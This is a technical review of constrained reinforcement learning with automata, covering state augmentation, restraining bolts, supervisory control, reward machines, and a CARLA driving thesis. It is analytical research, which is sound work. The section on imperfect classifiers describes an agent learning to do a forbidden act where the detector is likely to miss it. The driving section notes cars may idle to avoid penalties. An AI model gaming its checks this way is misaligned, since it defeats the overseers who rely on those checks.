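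### Charging for the approach to a violation

All the MuJoCo runs also used the dense cost from the Atari experiments, which penalizes the agent for getting close to a violation and reverses the penalty when it backs away. The extra term for a move from automaton state q to q′ is β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)), where Φ measures how near a state is to a violation.

Over an episode of T steps, these terms, discounted like any other reward, add up to

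β(γᵀΦ(q_T) − Φ(q₀)),

because every value of Φ in between appears once as a charge and once as a refund. All episodes start from the same automaton state, so Φ(q₀) is the same for every policy. The other term nearly vanishes in a long episode: with γ = 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. The shaping therefore hardly changes which policy is best.

Φ has to be re-estimated as the agent's behaviour changes, and Quint and colleagues update it only between episodes. If Φ changed during an episode, the bonuses it adds would no longer cancel the penalties.

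### Half Cheetah and Reacher

For Half Cheetah, the translation function turns a positive force on a joint into the token for right and a negative force into the token for left. The dithering rule applies to each of the six joints. Each joint has its own automaton, and the six embeddings add 18 numbers to the observation. A single automaton for all six joints would need 8⁶ = 262,144 states, and the agent would visit most of them too rarely to learn anything about them.

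| Agent | Violations per episode | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty, no automaton state | 82.8 ± 6.3 | 1,555 ± 27 |
| automaton state, λ = 0 | 80.6 ± 5.7 | 1,459 ± 32 |
| automaton state, λ = 1 | 73.1 ± 13.4 | 2,055 ± 452 |
| automaton state, λ = 10 | 62.3 ± 11.3 | 2,524 ± 437 |
| automaton state, λ = 100 | 43.3 ± 10.2 | 1,495 ± 165 |
| automaton state, λ = 1,000 | 16.7 ± 6.7 | 639 ± 30 |

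The first two rows differ only in the extra input, and their violations differ by less than the spread. This is expected, because an agent that isn't penalized for dithering has no incentive to use the automaton state. The table has no row for an agent with a penalty but no automaton state, so it doesn't show how much the input helps a penalized agent. A later driving study makes that comparison.

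A penalty of λ = 10 cut dithering by a quarter and raised the reward by more than 60 per cent. Rapid reversals may waste effort, and discouraging them may have led some agents to a better way of running. The spread of rewards fits this explanation. Unconstrained agents all ended up near 1,555, while the rewards at λ = 10 varied widely, as they would if only some runs had found the better gait. At λ = 100, dithering fell by almost half and the reward was about the same as the unconstrained agent's. At λ = 1,000, the agent lost more than half its reward and still dithered about 17 times per episode.

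Some of the remaining violations may come from the translation function, which keeps only the sign of each force. A joint whose force alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 breaks the rule just as much as one that jerks back and forth. PPO policies choose forces partly at random during training, so a joint that is meant to stay still will sometimes alternate in this way. A third token for very small forces would remove these cases.

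Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. Its overactuation rule adds up the sizes of the forces over three steps, in increments of 0.2, and forbids totals above 4. An automaton that checks every three-step window has to store the last two force amounts. If each amount can take 11 values, from 0 to 2, the automaton needs 121 states for the combinations and one for violations, which gives an embedding of six numbers.

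The unconstrained arm broke this rule 0.61 times per episode. Adding the automaton state without a penalty again left the rate practically unchanged, at 0.59. A penalty of 1 cut it to 0.02 with the same average reward, and a penalty of 10 cut it to zero with a slightly better reward. Larger penalties only made the arm worse at its task. Quint and colleagues also tried a version whose limit varies with the distance to the target, but no agent broke it, including the unconstrained one, so it can't show whether the method prevents violations.

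### Safety Gym

The Safety Gym experiments compare agents that differ only in whether they receive the automaton state. All use PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty automatically to keep the expected cost per episode below a limit, here 25. The two robots are Point, which turns and moves, and Car, which steers with two wheels. Each robot has three tasks (reaching a goal area, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at two levels of difficulty, which makes 12 environments. The layout changes at random in every episode.

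The figures below are fractions of an unconstrained PPO agent's scores. Return and final violations are averages over the last 25 episodes, while training cost covers all of training. Training cost matters most for a real robot that learns by trial and error, because collisions during training also do damage.

| Environment | Return, with / without automaton state | Final violations, with / without | Training cost, with / without |
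|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 0.750 / 0.918 | 0.427 / 0.925 | 0.281 / 0.503 |
| Point-Goal2 | 0.195 / 0.021 | 0.083 / 0.062 | 0.078 / 0.155 |
| Point-Button1 | 0.252 / 0.343 | 0.129 / 0.296 | 0.128 / 0.218 |
| Point-Button2 | 0.251 / 0.166 | 0.130 / 0.255 | 0.141 / 0.118 |
| Point-Push1 | 0.549 / 0.692 | 0.042 / 0.496 | 0.061 / 0.543 |
| Point-Push2 | 0.938 / 0.670 | 0.173 / 0.295 | 0.148 / 0.258 |
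| Car-Goal1 | 0.825 / 0.803 | 0.295 / 0.475 | 0.284 / 0.445 |
| Car-Goal2 | 0.005 / 0.021 | 0.011 / 0.046 | 0.079 / 0.108 |
| Car-Button1 | 0.022 / 0.018 | 0.083 / 0.039 | 0.071 / 0.118 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.031 / 0.009 | 0.147 / 0.009 | 0.076 / 0.078 |
| Car-Push1 | 0.737 / 0.882 | 0.032 / 0.387 | 0.069 / 0.420 |
| Car-Push2 | 0.256 / 0.025 | 0.086 / 0.115 | 0.124 / 0.202 |

Training cost was lower with the automaton state in 11 of the 12 environments. It fell by a factor of nine in Point-Push1 and six in Car-Push1, but the difference in Car-Button2 was negligible. Final violations were lower in nine environments.

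Quint and colleagues write that augmentation "strictly dominates" the baseline in six environments, meaning that it is at least as good on both cost and return and better on one of them. The table supports this count if cost means training cost. If it means violations at the end of training, augmentation dominates in only four: Point-Button2, Point-Push2, Car-Goal1 and Car-Push2. The paper's six also include Car-Button1 and Car-Button2, which show little about doing the task safely because both agents earned about 3 per cent or less of the unconstrained return. Still, the agent without the automaton state never beat the augmented agent on both return and either measure of cost.

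When augmentation doesn't improve both return and violations, it usually improves one and worsens the other. In Point-Push1, for example, it reduced the return by a fifth and final violations by more than 90 per cent. Whether a designer would want that trade depends on the cost limit of 25, and the normalised figures don't show which agents stayed below it.

These effects are large for an input that adds no information. A network may have trouble learning a summary of the nearest hazard from raw lidar while the penalty is also changing. But giving the policy the highest lidar reading directly, with no automaton, might help as much, and Quint and colleagues do not report testing this. They also give no spreads for these figures, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

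In further runs with fixed penalties, agents given the automaton state did better than agents without it at every penalty level in the environments the paper highlights. The dense cost improved the return for a given cost only when penalties were small. One likely reason is that violations are common early in training, so the agent gets plenty of examples even without a warning signal.

### Rules about things the agent cannot observe

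In all of these experiments, the automaton reads either the agent's own actions or sensor readings that the agent also has. But a rule may concern something the agent has no sensor for. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) addresses this case with a device named after the restraining bolts that control droids in Star Wars. The *bolt* has its own sensors, and its rules are written in temporal logic over finite sequences. Software converts each rule into an automaton. At each step, the bolt gives the agent the current automaton states, plus an extra reward whenever a rule's formula is satisfied. The agent never receives the bolt's sensor readings.

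One example is a robot waiter at a party. The robot knows where the drinks, snacks and guests are, but can't tell guests apart or remember whom it has served. The restraining bolt can identify guests, estimate their ages and record what they have received. Its rule is that the robot must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow this rule in about a minute.

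In Breakout, the restraining bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The agent observed only the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction, not the bricks. It learned to clear them in order by using the automaton state to track its progress. De Giacomo and colleagues chose training times long enough for the agent to find a policy that follows the rules, though not necessarily the best one. The examples therefore show that this kind of learning is feasible, but not how quickly or reliably it works.

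Their main theorem, which is stronger, is that the agent can learn an optimal policy from only its own features and the automaton states, using ordinary reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes that the agent's actions determine the probabilities of what happens next to both sets of features, and that the automaton states are always correct. The proof also requires that the bolt's hidden features make no difference to what happens next once the agent's features, the automaton states and the action are known.

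De Giacomo and colleagues justify this last step by noting that the next automaton state follows from the current one and the bolt's next readings. That is true, but the next readings may depend on the current ones. Suppose a warning light that only the bolt can detect stays on or off for long stretches, and the rule forbids pressing a button while it is on. The automaton needs only a normal state and a violating state, so its state doesn't show whether the light is on. After a violation, an agent with a memory would stop pressing for a while, but an agent that receives only the automaton state can't tell that the light was recently on once the automaton returns to normal.

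The condition fails even in the Breakout example, because the ball bounces off bricks that the agent can't observe. The agent still learned a suitable policy, so the method can work where the theorem doesn't apply, though the policy isn't guaranteed to be optimal. The condition always holds for rules about the agent's own actions, such as the rule against dithering, because the next token depends only on the action.

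The assumption that the automaton state is always correct is hard to meet with real sensors. Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, replaced the bolt's perfect readings with image classifiers that estimate the probability of each feature. A feature counts as present if its probability is at least 0.5, and the automaton changes state accordingly. If the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9, the agent also receives a small penalty, which encourages it to satisfy the rule in ways that can be detected clearly.

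The researchers tested this on a six-by-six grid with four rules, such as staying on the edge or visiting a particular corner only once. They inspected the reported agents and judged that all of them followed their rules. Under one rule, the agent could earn the same reward by passing through either of two corners. The classifier for one corner never gave a probability above 0.87, and the agent learned to go through the other. The method failed in Breakout, where the agent never learned to clear the left column.

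The same incentive could do harm when the automaton encodes a prohibition. If the classifier gives a forbidden event a probability below 0.5, the automaton doesn't register it and the agent receives no penalty. An agent that is rewarded for the forbidden behaviour would learn to do it where the classifier is most likely to miss it.

A bolt influences the agent only through the reward, and De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent will comply during or after training. To address this, *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, gives each action a formula that defines when the history permits it, and the agent chooses only among permitted actions. In the party example, the waiter may serve a guest a snack only if it is holding one and that guest hasn't had one before. The agent learned faster in this example than with the original bolt, probably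 because it didn't spend time trying forbidden actions. The product state also includes the bolt's current readings, which avoids the problem of hidden features, but the policy then needs everything the bolt senses as input.

### Policies that accept a new automaton

The embeddings that Quint and colleagues use are specific to one automaton. The three numbers for left 3 have no meaning under another rule, so a designer who changes the rule has to retrain the agent. Recent work instead trains one policy for a family of automata and gives it an embedding of the current automaton.

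This requires an encoder, a network that turns any automaton in the family into a list of numbers. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train the encoder first and then freeze it while the policy learns. Their automata describe tasks such as "reach 6, then 8, and never touch 2", with one final state for success and another for failure. After each token, the program replaces the automaton with a smaller one that describes the remaining task. Once the agent has reached 6, its remaining task is "reach 8 and never touch 2". An agent that started with that task gets the same embedding, so the policy can reuse what it has learned.

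For this to work, two automata should have the same embedding exactly when they describe the same task. The encoder learns a distance between automata that satisfies

d(A, B) = max over tokens x of ( |R(A, x) − R(B, x)| + γ d(A after x, B after x) ),

where R is 1 if the token completes the task, −1 if it makes the task fail and 0 otherwise. "Reach 8" and "reach 6, then 8" are at least 1 apart, because the token 8 completes one and not the other. Two automata are at distance zero only if no sequence of tokens can tell them apart. During training, a second network searches for the tokens that expose the largest difference.

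If the encoder is large enough and its training fully succeeds, the best policy that uses embeddings is as good as the best policy that uses the automata. In tests, the encoder gave distinct embeddings to all sampled automata with different tasks, including automata of 11 to 20 states when it had trained on automata of at most 10 states. The paper also proves that learning takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of automata in the family. This guarantee is weak in practice because the number of automata grows very quickly with the number of states and tokens. Five states and two tokens already allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, transition tables.

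*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up that tests the approach with teams of two or four agents. The agents share a grid where doors open only while an agent stands on the matching button. Each agent has its own task and receives the embeddings of all agents' remaining tasks. The team receives a reward when all tasks are complete.

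The comparison agents received only the original tasks and had to track their progress with an LSTM, a network with a learned memory. They could see the whole grid at every step, so in principle the LSTM could have tracked everything the automaton does. With two agents, none of these teams succeeded more than half the time. Teams that received updated automata, a frozen encoder and a shaped reward succeeded on 82 per cent of mixed tasks in one two-agent layout. This is better evidence for supplying the automaton state than the Half Cheetah results, because it compares the automaton with the obvious alternative of relying on the network's learned memory.

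Reward shaping mattered much more here than in Safety Gym. Each agent received a bonus for finishing its own task, in the same potential-based form as the dense cost, and without this bonus no team learned more than a poor solution. A team that earns nothing until it finishes every task may go a long time without a reward, whereas an untrained robot in Safety Gym often runs into hazards.

The frozen encoder made little difference for two agents but a large one for four. On tasks that include something to avoid, four-agent teams in one layout succeeded 76 per cent of the time with it and 34 per cent without it. These tasks are the closest to forbidden sequences, but a failure could mean either that agents touched the forbidden cell or that they ran out of time. Performance dropped on longer rules. The policies had trained on automata with at most five states. When tested on automata with up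 to ten, their success on tasks with something to avoid fell to 28 per cent in the other four-agent layout. A designer could give such a policy a new rule without retraining it, but would still have to test whether it follows that rule.

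## A simulated car: the same rules with and without the automaton's state

Bienhoff (2020) used a simulated car to compare penalised agents with and without the automaton state, a comparison missing from the Half Cheetah experiments. *Formal Language Constraints in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Vehicles* is a master's thesis from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, where most of Quint's group was based.

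### The car and its task

The car drives in CARLA, an open-source simulator with towns, traffic, pedestrians and changeable weather. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced the simulator in *CARLA* (2017), along with the driving task that Bienhoff uses. It has since become a common test bed, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use it.

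The car starts somewhere in town and has to reach a destination. A route planner tells it to turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, and to follow the lane everywhere else. An episode is a success if the car arrives within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. If the car hits anything, the episode ends and counts as a collision. If it neither arrives nor crashes within the time limit, the episode counts as a timeout.

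Bienhoff trained the agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains two networks that share most of their layers. The actor gives each action a probability, and the critic estimates the total future reward from the current situation. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the update makes that action more likely. At each step the agent receives one camera image, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and 18 numbers, including its speed, acceleration, position and the planner's command. It chooses among 49 combinations of seven steering angles (sharp, moderate or slight to either side, and straight) and seven pedal settings, from full throttle to full brake.

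The car earns one point for every metre it gets closer to its destination, and the reward also includes smaller terms for changes in speed, collision damage and leaving the lane. Each rule violation subtracts a fixed penalty, so a penalty of 1 cancels a metre of progress.

### Three rules about steering

The untrained car often left the road while turning, so two of the three rules concern intersections. *Strict Turn* forbids steering right when the command is to turn left, and vice versa. Its automaton has a start state and a violating state. From either state, steering the wrong way leads to the violating state and anything else leads to the start state, so the rule needs no memory, like the danger zone rule in Space Invaders.

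*Loose Turn* allows one slight steer in the wrong direction, which a car may need to stay in its lane. A second wrong steer in a row is a violation, and so is any moderate or sharp one. The automaton has five states: a start state, plus a warning state and a violating state for each direction. After a violation, every token leads back to the start state, so the next step can't be a violation. A car that steers sharply the wrong way for 100 steps therefore commits 100 violations of Strict Turn but only 50 of Loose Turn. An agent that receives the automaton state could learn when its next wrong steer won't count as a violation.

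*Dithering* forbids jerking the wheel from side to side. The translation function numbers the steering angles from −3 (sharp left) to 3 (sharp right), and the automaton has nine states, numbered −4 to 4, with violations at both ends. If the new token is on the same side as the current state, or if either is zero, the automaton moves to the state with the token's number. If they are on opposite sides, the next state is the token minus the current state, capped at 4 in either direction. Four slight steers in alternating directions are enough for a violation:

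| Steering | Token | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| slight left | −1 | −1 |
| slight right | 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| slight left | −1 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| slight right | 1 | 1 − (−3) = 4, a violation |

A sharp left followed by a slight right also reaches state 4, in only two steps. Every further reversal is another violation, so 100 alternating steers produce 97 violations. But one step of straight steering resets the automaton to zero, so a car that steers from sharp left to straight to sharp right and back never breaks the rule.

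The thesis's worked example contradicts its transition table. In the example, the automaton is in state −3, receives token 2 and moves to −4. The stated rule gives 2 − (−3) = 5, capped at 4, as does the table. Both states are violations, so the penalty for that step is the same, but the sign affects the next step. From state 4, a slight left is another violation and a slight right is fine. From state −4, the car would be penalized for continuing to the right but not for turning back to the left.

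The table also seems to contain an error. It sends the automaton from state −2 to state 4 on token −1, so easing a left turn from moderate to slight would count as a violation, although the same change in a right turn is allowed. If the program used the table as printed, the agents incurred penalties for some smooth steering.

### Collision rates with the three rules

Bienhoff tried penalties of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 for each rule, with and without the automaton state, and trained ten agents from different random seeds for every combination. Including ten unconstrained agents, there were 310 agents in total. Bienhoff tested each agent after 1 million training steps and again after 2 million. The table shows results for the unconstrained agents and some of the better settings, as percentages of episodes with standard deviations across seeds.

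| Rule, penalty and input | Steps | Success | Timeout | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unconstrained | 1 million | 26.1 ± 1.3 | 17.1 ± 1.8 | 56.8 ± 1.7 |
| unconstrained | 2 million | 26.8 ± 0.4 | 15.7 ± 6.4 | 57.5 ± 6.4 |
| Strict Turn, 1, with state | 1 million | 26.9 ± 0.2 | 27.1 ± 10.4 | 46.0 ± 10.3 |
| Strict Turn, 1, with state | 2 million | 26.6 ± 0.8 | 19.4 ± 7.7 | 54.0 ± 7.1 |
| Strict Turn, 10, without state | 1 million | 26.4 ± 2.0 | 19.1 ± 14.3 | 54.5 ± 13.3 |
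| Strict Turn, 10, without state | 2 million | 25.5 ± 2.4 | 30.1 ± 14.5 | 44.4 ± 13.4 |
| Strict Turn, 2, without state | 1 million | 27.1 ± 0.3 | 24.7 ± 11.3 | 48.2 ± 11.1 |
| Strict Turn, 2, without state | 2 million | 26.6 ± 1.4 | 24.5 ± 6.6 | 48.9 ± 5.7 |
| Loose Turn, 10, with state | 2 million | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 23.5 ± 5.1 | 50.5 ± 4.4 |
| Dithering, 2, with state | 2 million | 26.7 ± 1.0 | 20.0 ± 4.1 | 53.3 ± 4.4 |

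The two lowest collision rates, 46.0 and 44.4 per cent, both come from Strict Turn, but neither was repeated in the other test. One set of agents collided in 46.0 per cent of episodes after 1 million steps and 54.0 per cent after 2 million. The other set went from 54.5 to 44.4 per cent over the same period. The result for Strict Turn with a penalty of 2 and no automaton state is more convincing, because its collision rate was 8 to 9 points below the unconstrained rate in both tests.

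The thesis's abstract calls the decrease in collisions significant. Collisions were less frequent than for the unconstrained agents in 54 of 60 settings, but the typical reduction was small. The collision rate averaged over all settings was 54.9 per cent after 1 million steps and 54.1 per cent after 2 million, about 2 and 3 points below the unconstrained agents. Dithering gave the smallest improvement after full training, though its results varied less between seeds than those of Strict Turn.

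### The effect of the automaton state

Agents with the automaton state received it as a one-hot vector alongside the 18 other numbers in their input. The next table shows by how many percentage points this reduced the collision rate. A negative number means the agents with the state crashed more often.

| Rule | Steps | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Turn | 1 million | 6.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
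| Strict Turn | 2 million | −4.1 | 3.1 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −10.8 |
| Loose Turn | 1 million | −0.8 | −1.2 | 7.6 | −0.7 | 4.0 |
| Loose Turn | 2 million | 1.8 | 0.7 | −5.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Dithering | 1 million | 2.3 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Dithering | 2 million | −1.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | −2.7 |

The state helped in 15 of the 30 comparisons and hurt in the other 15, and the average difference is less than a tenth of a point. Runs with the same settings but different seeds often differed by ten points or more, so even an average over ten seeds is imprecise. Only the 10.8-point loss for Strict Turn and the 2.3-point gain for Dithering are more than twice their standard error. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences among 30.

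The largest gain in the table, 7.6 points for Loose Turn, is mostly due to one agent that learned to do almost nothing. It timed out in 94 per cent of its episodes and crashed in 4 per cent. The other nine agents with that setting crashed in about 59 per cent of episodes, a higher rate than with no rule. Without the idle agent, the gain shrinks to about 2 points.

There was little reason to expect the automaton state to help with Strict Turn. The policy already receives the planner's command and chooses the steering angle itself, so it has everything the rule depends on. The state adds only whether the previous step broke the rule, which doesn't affect the agent's next move. Bienhoff attributes the lack of benefit to the automaton having just two states, but a two-state automaton can store something useful, such as whether the agent has already passed a checkpoint.

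The automaton state should help most with dithering, because the agent gets a single image and no direct record of its earlier steering. Bienhoff concludes that the state does help here, because the automaton is more complex. The results halfway through training lean that way, with fewer collisions at four of the five penalties and an average gain of 1.3 points. After full training, the state helped at only two of the five penalties and made results slightly worse on average.

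I would not read this as evidence that the state fails to help agents follow the rule, because the thesis reports only successes, timeouts and collisions.

It never gives the number of violations. An agent with the state might dither far less and still crash just as often, if dithering isn't what causes the crashes. This problem didn't arise in the Safety Gym experiments, where the forbidden event was the collision itself.

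The thesis also does not test agents that received the automaton state without a penalty, or the previous steering angle without an automaton. The second comparison matters because the state of the Dithering automaton is often just the last steering angle. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives its driving policy the car's last steering, throttle and brake values directly. If this works as well as providing the automaton state, a designer needs the automaton only to detect violations.

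### Fewer collisions, more timeouts

The success rate stayed near 27 per cent under every rule, so almost every collision the agents avoided became a timeout. When Strict Turn cut collisions from 57.5 to 44.4 per cent, timeouts rose from 15.7 to 30.1 per cent and successes fell slightly. Bienhoff reasonably counts a timeout as much better than a crash. But the cars didn't learn to complete more turns, which was the purpose of the turn rules.

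They may have completed hardly any. In nine of the 60 sets of results, all ten agents had a success rate of 27.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.0. Separately trained agents would rarely match so closely unless they all completed the same easy routes and failed the rest. Bienhoff's point of comparison, the agent that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, succeeded in 26.5 per cent of episodes in unfamiliar weather. That figure is an average over four tasks:

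| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| straight road | 86% |
| one turn | 16% |
| any route, empty streets | 2% |
| any route, with traffic | 2% |

An agent that can only drive straight would score about 25 per cent on an equal mix of these tasks. The two agents also match less closely than they appear to, because a collision didn't end the episode in the original tests.

A car that can't turn safely has an incentive to stay away from intersections, because standing still earns no reward but avoids both the crash and the penalties for steering the wrong way. Collisions per kilometre would show whether the penalised cars drove more safely or just drove less. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report the distance between infractions for this kind of comparison, but Bienhoff gives only the share of episodes.

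Jaeger and colleagues reward the car for the share of the route it completes, and multiply that reward by a factor below one while the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. This can shrink the reward for moving forward but never make it negative, so soft rules alone can't make standing still the better choice. Subtracting a penalty could, if the penalty were larger than what the car earns by driving on.

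## Supervisors that disable actions: dead ends and lost reward

A hard constraint needs no penalty, but an action filter that checks only one step ahead fails if the agent runs out of permitted actions. Control engineers studied this problem long before deep reinforcement learning. In the early 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began to develop *supervisory control*, a theory of how to make factories, traffic systems and computer networks follow given rules by preventing certain events. The idea met resistance at first. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall that a reviewer for a leading journal declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

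### Events, supervisors and goals

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) models a system as an automaton that changes state when events occur, such as a machine finishing a part or breaking down. A *supervisor* observes the events and, after each one, determines which may come next. It can disable *controllable* events, such as starting a machine, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a breakdown. It doesn't choose among the events it leaves enabled, so it can remove some of a reinforcement learning agent's actions and leave the policy to pick from the rest.

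Disabling every controllable event would often enforce the rule, but nothing would get done. The goal is therefore to find the most permissive supervisor that enforces the rule. Ramadge and Wonham show that there is always a single most permissive solution, though it may permit nothing.

They also want the supervisor to be *non-blocking*, which means that from every state the supervised system can reach, some permitted sequence leads to a marked state. Marked states are the ones the designer has chosen as goals, for example "job complete, machine idle". Marked states and a monitor's violating states are both formally accepting states, so an accepting state means success in one literature and failure in the other.

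### A dead end and how to remove it

Suppose an agent has only two actions, left (L) and right (R), and the designer forbids the sequences LL, LRL and LRR. The automaton needs four states:

| Automaton state | next state after L | next state after R |
|---|---|---|
| start | seen L | start |
| seen L | violating | seen LR |
| seen LR | violating | violating |
| violating | – | – |

A one-step check lets the agent go left from the start because that completes no forbidden sequence, even though it leads to a dead end. The check then blocks a second left and permits right. After the agent goes right, both actions would cause a violation, so it has no permitted move.

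*Backward pruning* finds such mistakes in advance. It first removes the violating state. Then it removes every state from which no action leads to a remaining state, and repeats this step until no such states are left.

| Pass | State removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | seen LR | both actions lead to the violating state |
| 2 | seen L | L leads to the violating state, R to a removed state |
| 3 | none | the start state still permits R |

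The three forbidden sequences cover every way of continuing after a left move, so the resulting supervisor disables L from the start and the agent can only go right. The designer may not have intended this, and pruning reveals it before training begins. If the agent could also wait, and waiting reset the automaton, there would be no dead end and pruning would remove only the violating state.

Dead ends can also appear when a designer combines rules. After L, a rule against LL still allows R and a rule against LR still allows L, but the two together leave the agent no move. Ramadge and Wonham warn more generally that two non-blocking supervisors may block when they run together. The designer therefore has to prune the product of all the automata, which grows quickly as automata are added. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which have almost 10 million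 joint states.

The non-blocking condition detects a dead end only if the designer marks the correct states as goals. If every state is marked, a stuck agent is already at a goal, so the supervisor meets the condition. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) therefore defines non-blocking and deadlock-free supervisors separately. An agent can also be blocked when it can still move. The pruned supervisor above always permits a move to the right, but the agent will never reach a goal on the left.

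### What the designer has to know about the world

The pruning above needed only the automaton's transition table because every token was one of the agent's own actions, so nothing else could change the automaton's state. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, proves that a supervisor always exists for such rules if every prefix of a permitted sequence is also permitted. After each sequence, the supervisor enables exactly the actions that keep the extended sequence within the rule. By induction on sequence length, the agent can then produce all permitted sequences and no others.

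The designer can build this supervisor without knowing how the environment responds to actions. But Chen's theorem doesn't rule out dead ends, where the supervisor enables no action. Chen notes that the agent is then stuck and the episode ends early, though the agent hasn't broken the rule. Pruning the automaton removes these dead ends, as long as every action is available in every environment state. Chen assumes this, and treats a move into a wall as a legal move that leaves the agent where it is. If moving right were unavailable in the last cell of a corridor, an agent allowed only to move right would get stuck there, and the designer couldn't detect the problem from the automaton alone.

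The designer needs to know more when the tokens depend on how the world responds. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, 2026) describes a robot that has to reach a goal without entering a danger zone. From location 1, the robot can make a controllable move, c, to location 4, which is one step from the goal. There, an uncontrollable disturbance, d, may push it into the danger zone. The supervisor can't disable d, so it has to disable c, even though c is harmless in itself. To work this out, the designer must know that d can happen at location 4.

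The non-blocking condition guarantees only that reaching the goal remains possible. This supervisor satisfies it even though it disables c and one other move at location 1, so the robot can leave that location only if another disturbance pushes it the right way.

When some events are uncontrollable, backward pruning works on the product of the system and the rule's automaton, and it also removes any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. If the system has m states and the automaton n, Ramadge and Wonham's procedure finishes after at most mn rounds. One of their examples has a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, and the supervisor can close every door but one. It must keep the animals apart and always leave them a way back to their starting rooms. There are 25 combinations of positions, but the final supervisor needs only two states. When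 one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in its own.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the same theory to language-model agents, treating the results of their tool calls as uncontrollable events.

A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without a model of its environment, so Liu and colleagues ask when recorded data can replace a model. They require a supervisor that works for every system consistent with the records and with what the designer knows to be impossible. This standard is demanding because no number of recorded runs without a disturbance at location 4 proves that one can't happen there. The designer would need some other reason to rule it out.

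The theory requires only a list of possible events, not their probabilities. A one-in-a-million disturbance therefore restricts the supervisor as much as a common one, which is one reason researchers have developed shields that take probabilities into account.

### Q-learning under a supervisor

In *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022) use supervisors to restrict a learning agent. They believed their paper was the first to connect supervisory control with reinforcement learning, but *Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems based on a Reinforcement Learning* (Yamasaki and Ushio, 2003) had already used reinforcement learning to construct a supervisor from rewards.

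The designer can give Raman and colleagues' method a list of safe sequences, unsafe sequences or both. In an automaton for safe sequences, any action for which the designer drew no arrow leads to a violating state, which the automaton never leaves. In one for unsafe sequences, such an action leads back to the start state. This convention works only if the designer draws enough arrows, as with the dithering automaton in the Atari games.

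Before training, the designer uses Ramadge and Wonham's *controllability* condition to check whether a supervisor can enforce the rule. The condition requires that if an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence, the extended sequence is also permitted.

Raman and colleagues illustrate this with two factory robots. The first must deliver each item to a one-item buffer within five steps of picking it up, and the second empties the buffer. If the first robot picks up an item while the buffer is full and the second then breaks down, the first may miss its deadline, and the supervisor can no longer prevent this. The rule therefore fails the test. The most permissive rule that passes forbids the first robot from picking up an item unless the buffer is empty.

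This test doesn't detect dead ends. The rule against LL, LRL and LRR passes it automatically, because neither action is uncontrollable.

The agent learns by *Q-learning*, which keeps a table estimating future reward for each action in each environment state. Raman and colleagues keep a separate table for each combination of automaton states, which is the simplest form of state augmentation. At each step, the agent excludes the actions that lead directly to a violating state. From the rest, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. It then updates its estimate for that action using the reward and the highest estimate among the permitted actions at the next step.

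Leaving forbidden actions out of the update is important because the agent never tries them, so their estimates keep their starting values. If those values are zero and every step has a negative reward, a forbidden action will look better than any permitted one, and including it would inflate the estimates of all the actions leading up to it.

The algorithm checks only one step ahead and does no pruning. Under the rule against LL, LRL and LRR, the agent could go left, then right, and have no allowed action. To prevent this, the designer would have to prune the automaton first.

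### Reward machines

Raman and colleagues' tables also depend on the state of a *reward machine*. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a finite-state machine that reads events and outputs rewards. In the paper's example, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine has two working states, "no coffee" and "coffee", and moves from the first to the second when the agent reaches the coffee machine. Reaching the office in the "coffee" state earns one point and ends the task, while stepping on a decoration ends it with no points.

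The reward depends on both the agent's position and the machine state, as in a product state. A monitor with a penalty is a reward machine that gives a reward of −λ when it enters the violating state. Reward machines have the same limits as monitors, so they can't base a reward on an unbounded count.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to speed up learning. Because its transition rules are known, the agent can work out what reward each step would have earned in every other machine state. When it enters the office without coffee, it can learn that entering with coffee would have earned a point. This would also work for a monitor, since one left move could update the estimates for going left in every automaton state.

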